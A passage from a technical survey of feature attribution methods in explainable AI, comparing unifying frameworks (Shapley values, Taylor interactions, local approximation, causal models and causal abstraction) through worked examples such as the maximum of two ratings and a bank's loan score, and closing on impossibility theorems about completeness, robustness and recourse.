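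which is whatever the pair adds beyond the two separate effects. In larger sets, the alternating signs subtract everything that smaller sets already account for. An effect that needs two or more features is an interaction, and game theorists call it a Harsanyi dividend. The transform loses no information, since adding up m(T) over all subsets T of S gives back v(S).

In the running example the effects are 2 for x1, 1 for x2 and 2 − 2 − 1 + 0 = −1 for the pair. These are the same weights that appeared in the uniqueness proof for Shapley values. The Shapley value gives each member of a set an equal share of the set's effect:

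φ_i = Σ_{S ∋ i} m(S) / |S|.

Each rating is therefore assigned half of the −1, which gives (1.5, 0.5). Occlusion assigns the whole −1 to each rating, which gives (1, 0). Adding each feature on its own ignores the interaction and gives (2, 1).

Gevaert and Saeys (2024), in *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition*, extend this from a single input to the whole function. They write f as a sum of components, one for each set of features. With a zero reference and non-negative inputs, the maximum decomposes into

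max(x1, x2) = x1 + x2 − min(x1, x2),

and at (2, 1) the three components are 2, 1 and −1.

The components, including the interaction, depend on how we remove features as well as on the model. If an absent rating is 0 or 2 with equal chance, the average output at (2, 1) is 1.5 when we know neither rating, 2 when we know only x1, and 1.5 when we know only x2. So x1 now has an effect of 0.5, while x2 and the interaction have none.

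According to Gevaert and Saeys, every valid additive decomposition of this kind corresponds to some way of removing features. Three choices determine an attribution: the behaviour to explain, the decomposition, and the coefficients that combine the values of different feature sets. This holds even for methods developed without game theory in mind, such as permutation tests, which shuffle one column of a data set and measure how much the model's error grows. The framework excludes explanations that consist of a set of features, whereas Covert and colleagues allow them. This restriction lets Gevaert and Saeys define the choices more precisely, and their framework also covers methods that score groups of features.

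### Fourteen methods and one Taylor expansion

The same interactions can also be derived from a Taylor expansion. Deng, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions*, expand the model around the reference and group the terms by the features they contain. They prove that the terms containing exactly the features in S add up to m(S).

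This explains why the Shapley value and integrated gradients disagreed about (x1 + x2)³ at (5, 1), with zero as the reference. The expansion has four terms:

x1³ + 3x1²x2 + 3x1x2² + x2³ = 125 + 75 + 15 + 1.

Both methods give 125 to x1 and 1 to x2. The Shapley value splits the two mixed terms equally, so x1 receives 125 + 37.5 + 7.5 = 170. Integrated gradients splits each mixed term in proportion to the variables' powers, so x1 receives two thirds of the x1²x2 term and one third of the x1x2² term, for a total of 125 + 50 + 5 = 180.

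Deng and colleagues describe fourteen methods in this way. In their view, the methods differ mainly in how they share out the same effects. One of their examples is a model that recognises a study room with the score 3·book + 2·desk·lamp·book, where each object is 1 if present and 0 if absent. When all three are present, the score is 5. The Shapley value gives the book 3⅔, while occlusion gives it 5. Occlusion also gives 2 each to the desk and the lamp, so its attributions add up to 9.

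Deep Taylor decomposition is harder to fit into the framework. Its theorem covers only one neuron and its direct inputs. The theorem equates deep Taylor with the positive-weight rule, which can attribute an interaction's effect to excitatory inputs even when the interaction occurs only among inhibitory inputs.

The three networks for the maximum show why a theorem about the whole network would be less useful. All three compute the same function, so they have the same effects, 2, 1 and −1, but the positive-weight rule gave (1, 1), (2, 0) and (1.5, 0.5). These results divide the same effects by assigning x2 none, all and half of the −1 respectively, so the share has to change with the network. If the shares can vary that freely, the format excludes almost nothing. For instance, (10, −8) is also a weighted combination of 2, 1 and −1. The format constrains a method only when a rule fixes the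 shares in advance, as it does for the Shapley value.

Deng and colleagues also compared the rewritten formulas with the original methods on handwritten digits. The average difference was at most 0.16% for an exactly quadratic model and at most 2.69% for a small network with smooth activations. None of the seven methods tested passes relevance back through the layers, so the test did not check the formula for deep Taylor. The test was also easy, because the reference was the input with a little random noise added and the expansion only had to be accurate over a short distance. For gradient times input, the rewritten formula is the same as the original, so the error had to be zero.

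The Taylor expansion also does not exist at the kinks of a ReLU network, so Deng and colleagues analyze a smooth approximation of the network instead. The Möbius transform still works for ReLU networks because it needs only their outputs.

### How distortion depends on the same values

Rate-distortion explanation fits the framework of Covert and colleagues, although it is not among their 26 methods. One of their summary techniques selects the smallest set S of features whose value is at least some threshold. If that value is −D(S), where D is the distortion, and the threshold is −ε, the result is a smallest relevant set.

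The connection with Shapley values is closer than this, as the split of the distortion by Macdonald and colleagues shows. Let Z be the random output when we keep the features in S and draw the rest from the reference distribution. Its average is the interventional value v(S), and v(N) = f(x), so their formula becomes

D(S) = ½ [v(N) − v(S)]² + ½ Var[Z].

The first term uses only the quantities used to compute the Shapley value. In terms of interactions, v(N) − v(S) is the sum of all effects that depend on at least one missing feature.

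With a single reference, Z doesn't vary, so v completely determines the distortion. In the running example with a zero reference, dropping x2 while keeping x1 removes x2's own effect of 1 and the interaction of −1. These cancel, so D({1}) = ½(1 − 1)² = 0 and the smallest sufficient set omits x2. The Shapley value uses the same three effects but assigns x2 only half of the interaction, so x2 gets 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. This is nonzero because the Shapley value also counts the case in which x1 is absent.

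The variance matters once the reference is random. If an absent rating is 0 or 2 with equal chance, the values are:

| Known features | v(S) | Var[Z] | D(S) |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| x1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| x2 | 1.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| both | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Learning x2 doesn't change the average output, whether or not we already know x1, so the Shapley value of x2 is zero. But learning x2 before x1 halves the distortion, because the output can no longer fall to 0.

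Low distortion guarantees an accurate average. If D(S) is at most ε, then v(S) is within √(2ε) of the model's output. The reverse doesn't hold. Suppose an absent rating is 0 or 3 instead, and we know only x2. The output is then 1 or 3 with equal probability. The average is 2, the true output, but the distortion is ½.

We can combine the two approaches by using −D(S) as the value function and dividing the total among the inputs with Shapley's rule. In the table's example, knowing both ratings reduces the distortion by ½, of which x1 receives 3/8 and x2 receives 1/8. These shares measure how much knowing each rating helps to predict the output, but no longer whether the rating raised or lowered it. So the two theories summarise closely related quantities, and a user can change one part without changing the rest.

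### A simple model near the input

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, hold a different part fixed. For them, an explanation is a simple model g that imitates the original model f around the input:

g* = argmin_{g ∈ G} E_ξ [ ℓ(f, g, x, ξ) ].

Here ξ is random noise that produces altered inputs around x. The user chooses the class G of simple models, the noise distribution, how the noise combines with the input, and the loss ℓ that measures disagreement between f and g. The loss must be zero only when f and g agree throughout the neighbourhood, except possibly for a constant difference.

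Han and colleagues show that eight popular methods fit this description when g is linear. Some match the model's outputs and others match its slopes. The results below cover five of them at (2, 1), with zero as the reference where one is needed. SmoothGrad averages the slopes over noisy copies of the input.

| Method | Neighbourhood | What g matches | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Tiny shifts of the input | Slopes | (1, 0) |
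| SmoothGrad | Normal noise with standard deviation 1 | Slopes | (0.76, 0.24) |
| Integrated gradients | Scaled-down copies of the input | Slopes as the features are scaled | (2, 0) |
| KernelSHAP | Features switched on and off | Outputs | (1.5, 0.5) |
| Occlusion | One feature switched off at a time | Change in output | (1, 0) |

SmoothGrad's 0.76 is the probability that x1 remains the larger rating after noise is added, and its 0.24 is the probability that x2 becomes larger. Occlusion fits only if the definition is loosened slightly so that g approximates the drop in the output instead of the output itself.

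LRP and DeepLIFT don't fit the framework because they lack implementation invariance, meaning they can give different explanations for two networks that compute the same function. An approximation of a function must stay the same if the function does. Grad-CAM, which makes heatmaps from a network's last convolutional layer, also falls outside the framework. Han and colleagues group it with methods whose output doesn't properly depend on the model.

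They then prove what they call a no-free-lunch theorem. Let d(f, G) be the smallest worst-case loss that any simple model in G can achieve over all possible inputs. However accurate an explanation g* is in one neighbourhood, there is another neighbourhood in which its worst loss is at least d(f, G). The proof is short:

1. Take any explanation g*, and find the input where it disagrees most with f.
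2. Build a neighbourhood from the straight line between x and that input.
3. The worst loss in this neighbourhood is the worst loss of g* over all inputs.
4. No simple model has a worst loss below d(f, G), so neither does g*.

For the maximum of two ratings, x1 and x2, each between 0 and 2, let G contain the linear models with a constant. The best of these over the whole range is ½x1 + ½x2 + ½, which has an error of at most ½. Near (2, 1), g(x) = x1 equals the maximum exactly, but on the line from (2, 1) to (0, 2) its error grows to 2, well above the guaranteed minimum of ½.

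The theorem rules out a linear explanation that is accurate everywhere, unless the model itself is linear. This is less surprising than the name suggests, because a simple model can't reproduce a complicated one at every input. The proof also relies on a second neighbourhood chosen to make the explanation fail, and someone interested only in small changes around (2, 1) has no reason to care about (0, 2).

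An experiment by Han and colleagues shows the same problem with neighbourhoods that people use in practice. They trained a neural network to predict life expectancy from 20 facts about each country, then altered the features that each method had ranked as least important. If a ranking is good, altering those features should barely change the prediction. When they set the features to zero, integrated gradients, LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion and gradient times input did best. When they added Gaussian noise instead, SmoothGrad and the plain gradient did best, so the results depended largely on the choice of test.

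### Attributions as weighted averages of the model

Two recent frameworks keep only linearity and a form of continuity from the usual axioms. In *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025) begin with a model simple enough that they feel confident explaining it. The model outputs 1 inside a rectangle and 0 outside. If x1 lies within the rectangle's range for the first feature, that feature's score is the width of the range for the second. A wide range for x2 makes the condition on x2 easy to meet, so meeting the condition on x1 matters more.

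A sum of such blocks can approximate any continuous model on a bounded set of inputs, as small steps approximate a smooth slope. Adding up the blocks' scores and making the blocks ever smaller gives an attribution for the whole model. With two features, this choice of block scores gives each feature the model's average output when that feature is fixed and the other is uniformly random. For the maximum at (2, 1), with ratings between 0 and 2, the scores are (2, 1.25). They add up to 3.25, although the output is 2, because the construction does not require completeness.

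A classical result, the Riesz–Markov theorem, covers the general case. If an attribution is linear in the model and changes little when the model's outputs change little, then each feature's score is a weighted average of the outputs, with weights that may be negative. Taimeskhanov and Garreau recover three methods in this way, all of which average the output with one feature fixed. The Shapley value with a fixed reference fits too. In the running example, the score of x1 is

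½ f(2, 0) − ½ f(0, 0) + ½ f(2, 1) − ½ f(0, 1) = 1.5.

Integrated gradients does not fit because it depends on the model's slopes, which can change a great deal while the outputs hardly change. For example, adding 0.01 · sin(1000(x1 − x2)) to a model never changes its output by more than 0.01, but it raises the first feature's integrated gradients score at (1, 1) by 10 when the reference is (0, 0).

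Taimeskhanov and Garreau justify dropping completeness by arguing that the usual axioms are too restrictive. For smooth models, these axioms force an attribution to equal a slope times the distance from the reference, plus a remainder bounded by the model's curvature. But this restriction is weak when the model is strongly curved. Integrated gradients and the Shapley value both satisfy the axioms, yet they gave (2, 0) and (1.5, 0.5) for the maximum. Smoothing the kink in the maximum doesn't make the restriction strong, because the curvature there grows without limit as the smoothed function approaches the original.

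Fanale (2026), in *GRALIS*, covers more methods with a related theorem. The common form is

φ_i = ∫ w(q) Δ_i(q) dμ(q),

where Δ_i(q) is a contribution of feature i, w(q) is its weight, and q runs over whatever the method averages. For Shapley values, q is a set of features and Δ_i is the gain from adding feature i to it. For integrated gradients, q is a position on the path and Δ_i is the slope there times the feature's distance from the reference. Allowing slopes in the integral brings in the method that the previous framework excluded.

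Fanale uses the Riesz representation theorem to show that, within a given function space, any additive, linear and continuous attribution can be represented in exactly one way for each feature. Each method therefore has one set of weights, but the result doesn't establish which method is correct. Linearity also excludes a good deal, including standard Grad-CAM, which replaces negative totals with zero. If two models have totals of 1 and −2 at some position, their separate heatmaps show 1 and 0, but the heatmap of their sum shows 0 rather than 1. LIME fits the framework only without the penalty often used to keep its explanations short, because the penalty makes its scores nonlinear in the model's outputs.

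No linear framework covers smallest sufficient sets. The models x1 and −x1 both have {x1} as their smallest sufficient set, but their sum is constant, so its smallest sufficient set is empty.

Fanale also combines Shapley weights with integrated gradients in a new method. When a model is a sum of products, this method assigns only 1/d of any interaction among d features. For x1 · x2 at (1, 1), with zero as the reference, each feature receives ¼, which leaves half of the output unattributed. Fanale gives an exact formula for this gap. Shapley values and integrated gradients, used separately, would each attribute the full output.

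### What the frameworks leave open

Sarpong and Commey come closest to including every method that produces scores. They make the conservation rule one of their five choices, so their framework covers LRP without redefining it. However, the framework only classifies the methods and has no single formula that generates them all. Some of the choices also apply to only one family of methods. For example, a user of LRP has to specify a conservation rule, but a user of KernelSHAP does not.

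| Framework | Held fixed | Left open | Fits | Does not fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covert and colleagues | Influence is the effect of removal | Removal, behaviour, summary | SHAP, LIME, occlusion, sufficient sets | Integrated gradients, LRP |
| Gevaert and Saeys | The same, for scores only | Behaviour, decomposition, coefficients | Shapley variants, occlusion, permutation tests | Sufficient sets, LRP |
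| Deng and colleagues | Scores divide Taylor effects | Each feature's share of an effect | Shapley values, integrated gradients, deep Taylor one layer at a time | Sufficient sets |
| Han and colleagues | A simple model imitates f nearby | Model class, noise, how noise is applied, loss | LIME, KernelSHAP, gradients | LRP, DeepLIFT, Grad-CAM |
| Taimeskhanov and Garreau | Scores are linear and continuous in f | Weights on the outputs | Conditional averages, Shapley values with a fixed reference | Integrated gradients, sufficient sets |
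| Fanale | Scores are linear and continuous in f | Contributions and their weights | SHAP, integrated gradients, LIME without a penalty | Standard Grad-CAM, sufficient sets |
| Sarpong and Commey | One score per feature | Five specification choices | Shapley values, integrated gradients, LIME, LRP | Sufficient sets |

The main objection to all these frameworks is that a common notation doesn't determine which setting is right. Two people can agree that the effects in the running example are 2, 1 and −1 and still disagree about which features the −1 should be attributed to. Most of the papers that introduced these frameworks address this by offering some way to choose a setting.

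Covert and colleagues argue that features should be removed according to their conditional distribution, since only this is consistent with the rules of probability. Their argument would settle the dispute between conditional and interventional values in favour of conditional ones. But it doesn't answer the objection that conditional values give credit to features the model never uses, so it will mainly persuade people who want to know what the features reveal about the output.

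Han and colleagues propose a test they call model recovery. If the original model is already simple enough to belong to G, the explanation should reproduce it. For the loan model, the plain gradient returns the two weights, 3 and −2, and passes. Gradient times input returns 12 and −6 for the rejected applicant, so it fails. They admit that a small change to the loss would correct this, which suggests that the failure is mostly a matter of units. The test is more revealing for sin(πx) at x = 1. The output is zero at both x = 0 and x = 1, so a method that only switches the feature on and off can't detect that the feature matters. But for models too complicated to recover, the user still has to choose the neighbourhood.

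Deng and colleagues propose three principles: an attribution should cover nearly all of the Taylor terms, give each effect only to the features involved, and distribute all of that effect. Deep Taylor fails the second principle and occlusion fails the third. Six of the fourteen methods pass all three, including Shapley values and integrated gradients, which gave different attributions for (x1 + x2)³. Deng and colleagues say that passing doesn't make an attribution ideal. They suggest that Shapley values may suit images better because integrated gradients tends to favour bright pixels, but this judgement concerns one use and doesn't follow from the framework. In a later talk, *Unified Explanation of DNN Inference Logic & Representation*, Deng (2025) said that the lack of a ground truth makes it hard to guarantee that explanations are faithful.

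Taimeskhanov and Garreau would choose the weights by optimising an evaluation measure. They worked this out for linear models whose important features are known, using recall, the fraction of those features that score above a threshold. Their solution puts no condition on the unimportant features, so a method that gave every feature a high score would also be optimal. A measure that penalises high scores for unimportant features could rule that out, but both measures require knowing the important features in advance.

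Sarpong and Commey think it is usually ill-posed to ask which explanation is correct, because this amounts to asking which axioms someone prefers. They propose a ten-item checklist for reporting the assumptions behind an attribution, rather than a best method. In the loan example, such a report would show the rejected applicant why income counted as +12 in one explanation and −3 in the other, but the bank would still have to decide which explanation to send.

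## The case for causal models as the common ground

The bank in the loan example has two correct lists of numbers and no mathematical reason to prefer one. In *Explainable AI is Causality in Disguise*, Karimi (2026) argues that the causal model, which lies outside the mathematics, makes an explanation right or wrong. A causal model describes what produces what, and therefore what would happen if something changed. According to Karimi, there is a right answer, and methods disagree because researchers have hardly tried to find this model.

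### Observing, intervening and asking what would have happened

A structural causal model has an equation for each variable, stating how its causes produce it, and a probability distribution over background factors that the model doesn't explain. The equations run from cause to effect. If income affects debt, a pay rise changes a person's debt, but paying off the debt doesn't change their income.

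Suppose loan applicants have an income of 4 or 6 with equal chance, and

debt = 6 − income + spending,

where spending is a background factor that is 1 or 3 with equal chance, whatever the income. The bank still scores three times income minus twice debt and lends at 10 or above. The refused applicant has an income of 4 and a debt of 3. We can now ask three different questions about a debt of 1:

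- What score do we expect when we observe a debt of 1? Only people with an income of 6 owe so little, so the score is 18 − 2 = 16.
- What would the average score be if we intervened and set everyone's debt to 1? Incomes would stay at 5 on average, so the answer is 15 − 2 = 13.
- What would the refused applicant have scored with a debt of 1? This person's income is 4, so the answer is 12 − 2 = 10, which is just enough for the loan.

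The last question is a counterfactual, because it asks what would have happened in one particular case. It can be answered by working out the background factors from what did happen, changing the variable, and running the equations again. If the same applicant had earned 6, for example, the spending of 1 would have stayed the same, the debt would have been 1 and the score 16. Changing the income in the bank's formula but leaving the debt at 3 gives 12 instead. Karimi makes this criticism of methods that advise rejected applicants by changing one feature at a time. Getting a degree, for instance, also changes a person's age and salary.

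Judea Pearl, who developed much of this theory, arranged the three kinds of question on a ladder, with observation at the bottom. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, warn that evidence from one rung doesn't justify claims on the next. In one of their examples, a language model refuses harmful requests. If we can predict refusals from the activity in one layer, we know only that the layer carries information about them. If we overwrite that activity and the refusals change, we know that the activity affects refusals under the conditions we tested. We still don't know whether we have found the mechanism of refusal, or whether the same change would work against new ways of tricking the model.

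### Karimi's two theorems

Karimi sorts the questions that people ask of explanations into six and matches them to Pearl's ladder:

| Subject | Question | Rung |
|---|---|---|
| Data | What explains the distribution of the data? | Observation |
| Data | What underlying factors generate the data? | Observation |
| Model | How does the model turn inputs into outputs? | Intervention |
| Model | How do its internal mechanisms work? | Intervention |
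| Decision | Why did the model make this decision for this input? | Counterfactual |
| Decision | Why would the decision differ if the input had been different? | Counterfactual |

The sufficiency theorem states that anyone with the true causal model can answer all six questions accurately and completely if the model has no loops and no unmeasured common causes. The proof covers the questions one at a time. The equations and the background distribution give the distribution of the data, following the equations forward shows how inputs become outputs, and the three-step procedure answers the counterfactuals. The necessity theorem states that any model with a different equation or a different background distribution gives a wrong answer to at least one question.

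Much of this follows from a definition. Karimi calls an answer accurate and complete if it exactly matches what the true causal model predicts. The sufficiency theorem then means that someone who has the true model can report what it predicts. The substantive result, that one set of equations answers all three kinds of question, is Pearl's. The dispute is over the definition. Someone who thinks that an explanation should be short, or should divide the output by Shapley's axioms, will reject it, and the proof gives them no reason to change their mind.

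The necessity theorem adds even less. Just before it, Karimi assumes that any two different causal models answer at least one of the six questions differently. The true model's answers are correct by definition, so the theorem's conclusion that any other model must get at least one answer wrong follows immediately.

The assumption can also fail. Suppose we describe the applicants by their thrift, defined as 4 − spending. The equation becomes debt = 10 − income − thrift, but it still predicts the same data, the same effects of changing income or debt, and the same counterfactuals for every applicant. The two models could differ only on the question about underlying factors, and only if we insist that spending is the real factor and thrift is not.

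Karimi's appendix has a more informative argument, which goes through the questions and shows what we cannot learn from statistics alone. Two variables may be correlated because one causes the other or because they share a cause, and we may not be able to tell which from the data. (One of the appendix's examples doesn't work. If X and Y both cause Z and nothing else connects them, X and Y are uncorrelated, so we can distinguish this case from the others using the data.) The argument shows that we need some causal knowledge, but not that we need the whole true model. The refused applicant who asks whether a smaller debt would have been enough needs the bank's formula and their own income, not a causal model of household finances. The argument is also weak when the question is how a model turns inputs into outputs. Karimi worries that hidden causes could distort the observed relation between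 the two, but anyone with access to the program can give it any input and see the output.

Karimi denies that the theorems are a tautology and compares the true causal model to the Bayes-optimal classifier, the best predictor anyone could build from the true probabilities. Nobody has that classifier either, but it defines the limit that real ones approach. This is a reasonable defence of having an ideal, but developers can test a classifier on new cases, while nobody can observe what an applicant's debt would have been with a different income. That makes it much harder to tell how close an explanation is to the ideal.

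### Whose causal model?

Karimi concludes that researchers should stop inventing attribution methods and look for causal variables and the relations between them. The variables have to mean something to people, because even a perfect causal model of pixels would not help anyone. Karimi admits that this replaces one hard problem with another. Hidden common causes can mislead researchers, several causal diagrams may fit the same data, and the examples needed can grow exponentially with the number of variables. In return, explanations should last longer, because usually only one mechanism changes when circumstances change, and an explanation built on the others remains valid. Karimi also accepts that correlations may be enough for someone who only wants to spot a pattern or a bias.

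But a prediction involves two causal models, one of the world that produced the features and one of the program that reads them. Karimi criticises LIME for changing features independently, since this ignores how the features cause one another in the world. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum had defended interventional Shapley values, which also change features independently, arguing that this is what happens when we set a program's inputs. Both arguments are causal, and they conflict because they concern different systems. Causal language makes the source of the disagreement easier to see, but the user still has to say which system the explanation is about.

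### Matching a network to an algorithm

Nobody has to discover the program's causal model, because a neural network is already a set of equations and we can set any unit to any value. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, point out that we therefore know all the low-level causal facts about a network and still don't understand it. They look for a simpler causal model that people can follow and that the network really implements. Their test works like this:

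1. Write a simple algorithm as a causal model. For the maximum of two ratings, the algorithm could compute the excess, which is the amount by which x1 exceeds x2 or else zero, and add it to x2.
2. Choose which units of the network should correspond to the excess.
3. Run the algorithm and the network on a base input and on a second input. Then repeat the base run with the excess, or the corresponding units, set to the value from the second run. This is an interchange intervention.
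4. Compare the outputs. If they agree for every pair of inputs, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network. If they agree only some of the time, the fraction measures how good the match is.

If the base is (2, 1) and the second input is (0, 2), where the excess is 0, the algorithm now returns 1 + 0 = 1. The second unit of the network ReLU(x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2) computes the excess, so the network also returns 1. The two agree for every other pair of non-negative inputs.

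The network ReLU(x1) + ReLU(x2 − x1) fails the test. Its units output 2 and 0 on the base input and 0 and 2 on the second. Copying the first unit's value from the second input into the base run gives 0, copying the second unit's gives 4, and copying both gives 2. No other choice of units can help, because the hidden layer is identical at (2, 1) and (2, 0), while the excess is 1 at the first and 2 at the second. This experiment from causal abstraction confirms what supporters of layer-by-layer explanation had said, that these networks work differently even though they compute the same function.

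Geiger and colleagues applied the test to a network they had built by hand to check whether two pairs of shapes both match or both differ. Three shapes in four positions give 81 inputs, and there are 81³ = 531,441 ways to replace two variables at once using values from other inputs. The network and the algorithm gave the same output in every case.

Causal models also describe many existing methods in the same terms. Activation patching copies activity from one run to another, which is an interchange intervention. Causal mediation analysis measures how much of an input's effect passes through certain units. Circuit analysis, concept erasure and steering can also be described this way. Feature attribution has a smaller role. LIME compares only the outputs of two models, so it doesn't test what happens between input and output. Integrated gradients can compute the result of an interchange intervention,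 since its scores add up to the change in output, but making the change and running the network is faster.

The weak point is the choice of units. A network may spread one variable over many units, so researchers first transform the layer's activity and then look for the variable there. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if any reversible transformation is allowed, then under fairly mild assumptions any network that solves a task can be matched to any algorithm that solves it. One assumption is that no layer loses information about the input, so the proof doesn't apply to the second network for the maximum.

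Sutter and colleagues then looked for such matches in Pythia, a family of language models. The task was to name the person who receives something. If Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it away, the answer is Juana. With flexible transformations, an algorithm for this task matched models with random weights in 100% of interchange interventions, even though those models could not do the task. With linear transformations, a nearly perfect match appeared only after full training. The flexible transformations had evidently created the structure they were meant to detect. Allowing only linear transformations avoids this problem but assumes that networks store information linearly, and there is evidence that they sometimes don't.

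Philosophers had already met this problem in a more general form. If any mapping between physical and computational states is acceptable, then a great many physical systems implement a great many computations. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) makes this connection and suggests that the problem is best studied through generalisation and prediction. A match that holds only for the inputs used to find it would then be weak evidence that a system implements a computation. This requirement is sensible, but it doesn't yet determine how complicated a transformation may be.

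### Features, training data and components together

A prediction also has causes other than its input. The training examples shaped the weights, and the units and layers carried out the calculation. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that three research communities have studied these influences separately while using much the same techniques:

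| Technique | Input features | Training data | Model components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change one and see what happens | Occlusion | Leave-one-out retraining | Causal tracing |
| Average over many subsets | SHAP | Data Shapley | Neuron Shapley |
| Use gradients | Integrated gradients | Influence functions | Attribution patching |
| Fit a linear model | LIME | Datamodels | COAR |

Datamodels, for example, predicts a model's output from which records were in its training set. LIME predicts the output from which features are present in the input, and COAR predicts it from which of the model's components are left switched on.

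Attribution to training records raises the same difficulties as attribution to inputs. At (2, 2), removing either credit rating leaves the maximum at 2, so occlusion gives both ratings zero. If a training set contains the same record twice, removing one copy may likewise change almost nothing. Data Shapley deals with this by averaging a record's effect over subsets of the data, but each subset requires training a new model.

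Zhang and colleagues expect researchers to benefit from borrowing methods from one kind of attribution for another, and from combining them. For example, component attribution may find neurons that encode a bias even when feature attribution shows no reliance on a sensitive feature. This is a good practical argument, but shared techniques don't amount to a shared theory. The closest thing to a theory here is Han and colleagues' account of feature attribution as local approximation, which Zhang and colleagues extend to data and components only as a hypothesis. They also acknowledge the opposing view that the three fields have different aims and would do better to develop separately.

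### A complete causal model and an undecided share

For the running example, y = max(x1, x2) is the entire causal model of the computation, yet x2's share could still be 0, ½ or 1. With zero as the reference, removing x2 leaves y unchanged when x1 is present and lowers it by 1 when x1 is absent. Both are causal effects, and the causal model gives no basis for ranking one above the other.

Causal theorists who want a single number therefore have to add something. Janzing, Blöbaum and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions*, imagine three people who write a document in turn, each adding a section. We could measure each person's contribution by the information in their own section, or we could say the last person had the most influence because they could have changed the whole document. Janzing and colleagues prefer the first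 measure for their purposes but say that both are valid. They find that a variable's contribution depends on which others we already know, and they remove this dependence by using Shapley's formula to average over all orderings of the variables.

Other causal methods adopt the same rule. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (2026) takes the effects of a sequence of actions from a causal model and divides the credit among them with Shapley values. *Multiply-Robust Causal Change Attribution* (2024), which explains differences between two samples of data, offers a choice between Shapley values and following the causal order. The order matters in the running example, where x2 would get 0 if x1 came first and 1 if x2 came first. But neither rating causes the other, so there is no causal order to follow.

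There is also a measure that comes from the theory of causation itself. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, define a cause's degree of responsibility as 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on that cause. *From Verification to Causality-based Explications* (2021) discusses it alongside Shapley values, and an election shows how they differ:

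| Result | Responsibility of each vote for the winner | Shapley value of each vote for the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 11–0 | 1/6 | 1/11 |
| 6–5 | 1 | 1/6 |

In the 11–0 election, five other voters would have to switch before one vote could decide the result. The Shapley values treat an absent vote as a vote for the opponent. They add up to 1, unlike the degrees of responsibility. Both columns use the same votes and counting rule, so no further fact about the election could show that either is mistaken.

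A causal theorist can reply that the demand for shares was the mistake. Joshi and colleagues advise researchers to state exactly which quantity they want and which intervention defines it. For x2 at (2, 1), that produces questions with definite answers:

- If we lower x2 to 0 and keep x1 at 2, the output doesn't change.
- If x1 is 0, raising x2 from 0 to 1 raises the output by 1.
- If we raise x2 to 3 and keep x1 at 2, the output rises by 1.

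The answers are the same for all three networks. The question "How much of the 2 belongs to x2?" doesn't specify an intervention, so according to this reply it has no answer. The philosopher James Woodward similarly argues that explaining anything means showing what it depends on and how it would have differed if other things had been different.

This seems the right answer for an applicant who wants to know what to change. It becomes harder to apply as the number of features grows, because the combinations of removals multiply. Somebody has to choose which combinations to report, and reducing them to one number per feature means deciding again how to weigh them. Some people also need to divide credit. Zhang and colleagues mention that companies use data attribution to value the records they buy from suppliers. If two suppliers provide the same useful record, removing either copy alone may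 not hurt the model, but the buyer still has to decide how much to pay each supplier.

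## Proofs that some desirable properties cannot hold together

Some researchers list a few properties that people want from an explanation and prove that they cannot all hold together. The theorems about smallest sufficient sets concerned computing time, but these conflicts would remain however fast the computer. These proofs are the strongest evidence skeptics have against a single theory, so it matters which methods and properties each one covers.

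### Scores that stay fixed and scores that add up

The loan model's weights, 3 for income and −2 for debt, are the same for every applicant, but the contributions of +12 and −6 are specific to one applicant. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019) built on this difference in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*. They proved that no method with one score per feature can have both of two properties for all piecewise linear models, which include ReLU networks. The first property, weak dependence, requires the scores to stay the same as long as the input stays within one linear piece. The second, a loose form of completeness, requires only that someone who knows the scores and the input can work out the model's output.

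Under the usual definition of completeness the conflict is immediate, because the output varies within a piece and scores that add up to it must vary too. Under the looser definition the conflict is harder to show. In the loan model, the weights and the applicant's features are enough to work out the score. But if the bank gives every applicant 5 extra points, the refused applicant's score rises from 6 to 11 while the weights stay the same, so the weights and features no longer determine it. A linear model with D features has D weights and a constant, and a list of D scores cannot also include the constant. Subtracting the output at a reference cancels the constant in the loan model, but not in a network where the reference lies in a piece with a different constant.

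D scores could technically hold D + 1 numbers if we merged two of the numbers into one by alternating their digits, but nobody could read the merged score as a measure of importance.

Integrated gradients satisfy completeness and therefore lack weak dependence. Srinivas and Fleuret illustrate this with a function that equals x1 + 3x2 when both features are at most 1, and 3x1 + x2 when both are above 1. With (0, 0) as the reference, the scores are (2.5, 3.5) at the input (1.5, 1.5), (4, 4) at (2, 2) and (10, 6) at (4, 4). At all three inputs, a small change in x1 has three times the effect of the same change in x2, yet the order of the scores reverses. The scores correctly account for the whole path from the reference, but they don't reliably reflect local effects.

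Srinivas and Fleuret avoid the conflict by using more than D numbers. In a ReLU network, the output exactly equals the sum of each feature times its slope and each internal constant times its own slope. This longer list, which they call full-gradients, has both properties, but it includes a score for every constant in the network. To turn it into a single picture, they take absolute values and rescale them, so the scores no longer add up exactly to the output.

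### Advice that works and advice that changes smoothly

People often want an explanation to show what they could change to get a better decision, which researchers call recourse. They also want similar people to receive similar explanations. Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022) proved in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* that these two goals can conflict. They call an attribution recourse sensitive if it points towards a change the person can make that would improve the outcome enough, and robust if it is a continuous function of the input, so it never jumps.

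One of their examples came from van Erven's frustrating attempts to get a photograph accepted for a Dutch railway card. Suppose a website accepts a portrait only if the person and the background differ enough in brightness. Let x be the person's average brightness minus the background's, and suppose the site requires x² to be at least 1 and the user can change x by at most 1. At x = −0.5 the only useful advice is to make the person darker, and at x = 0.5 it is to make the person brighter. Advice that changes continuously from negative to positive must be zero somewhere in between, so it gives no direction to a user there, who could have succeeded by moving one way or the other.

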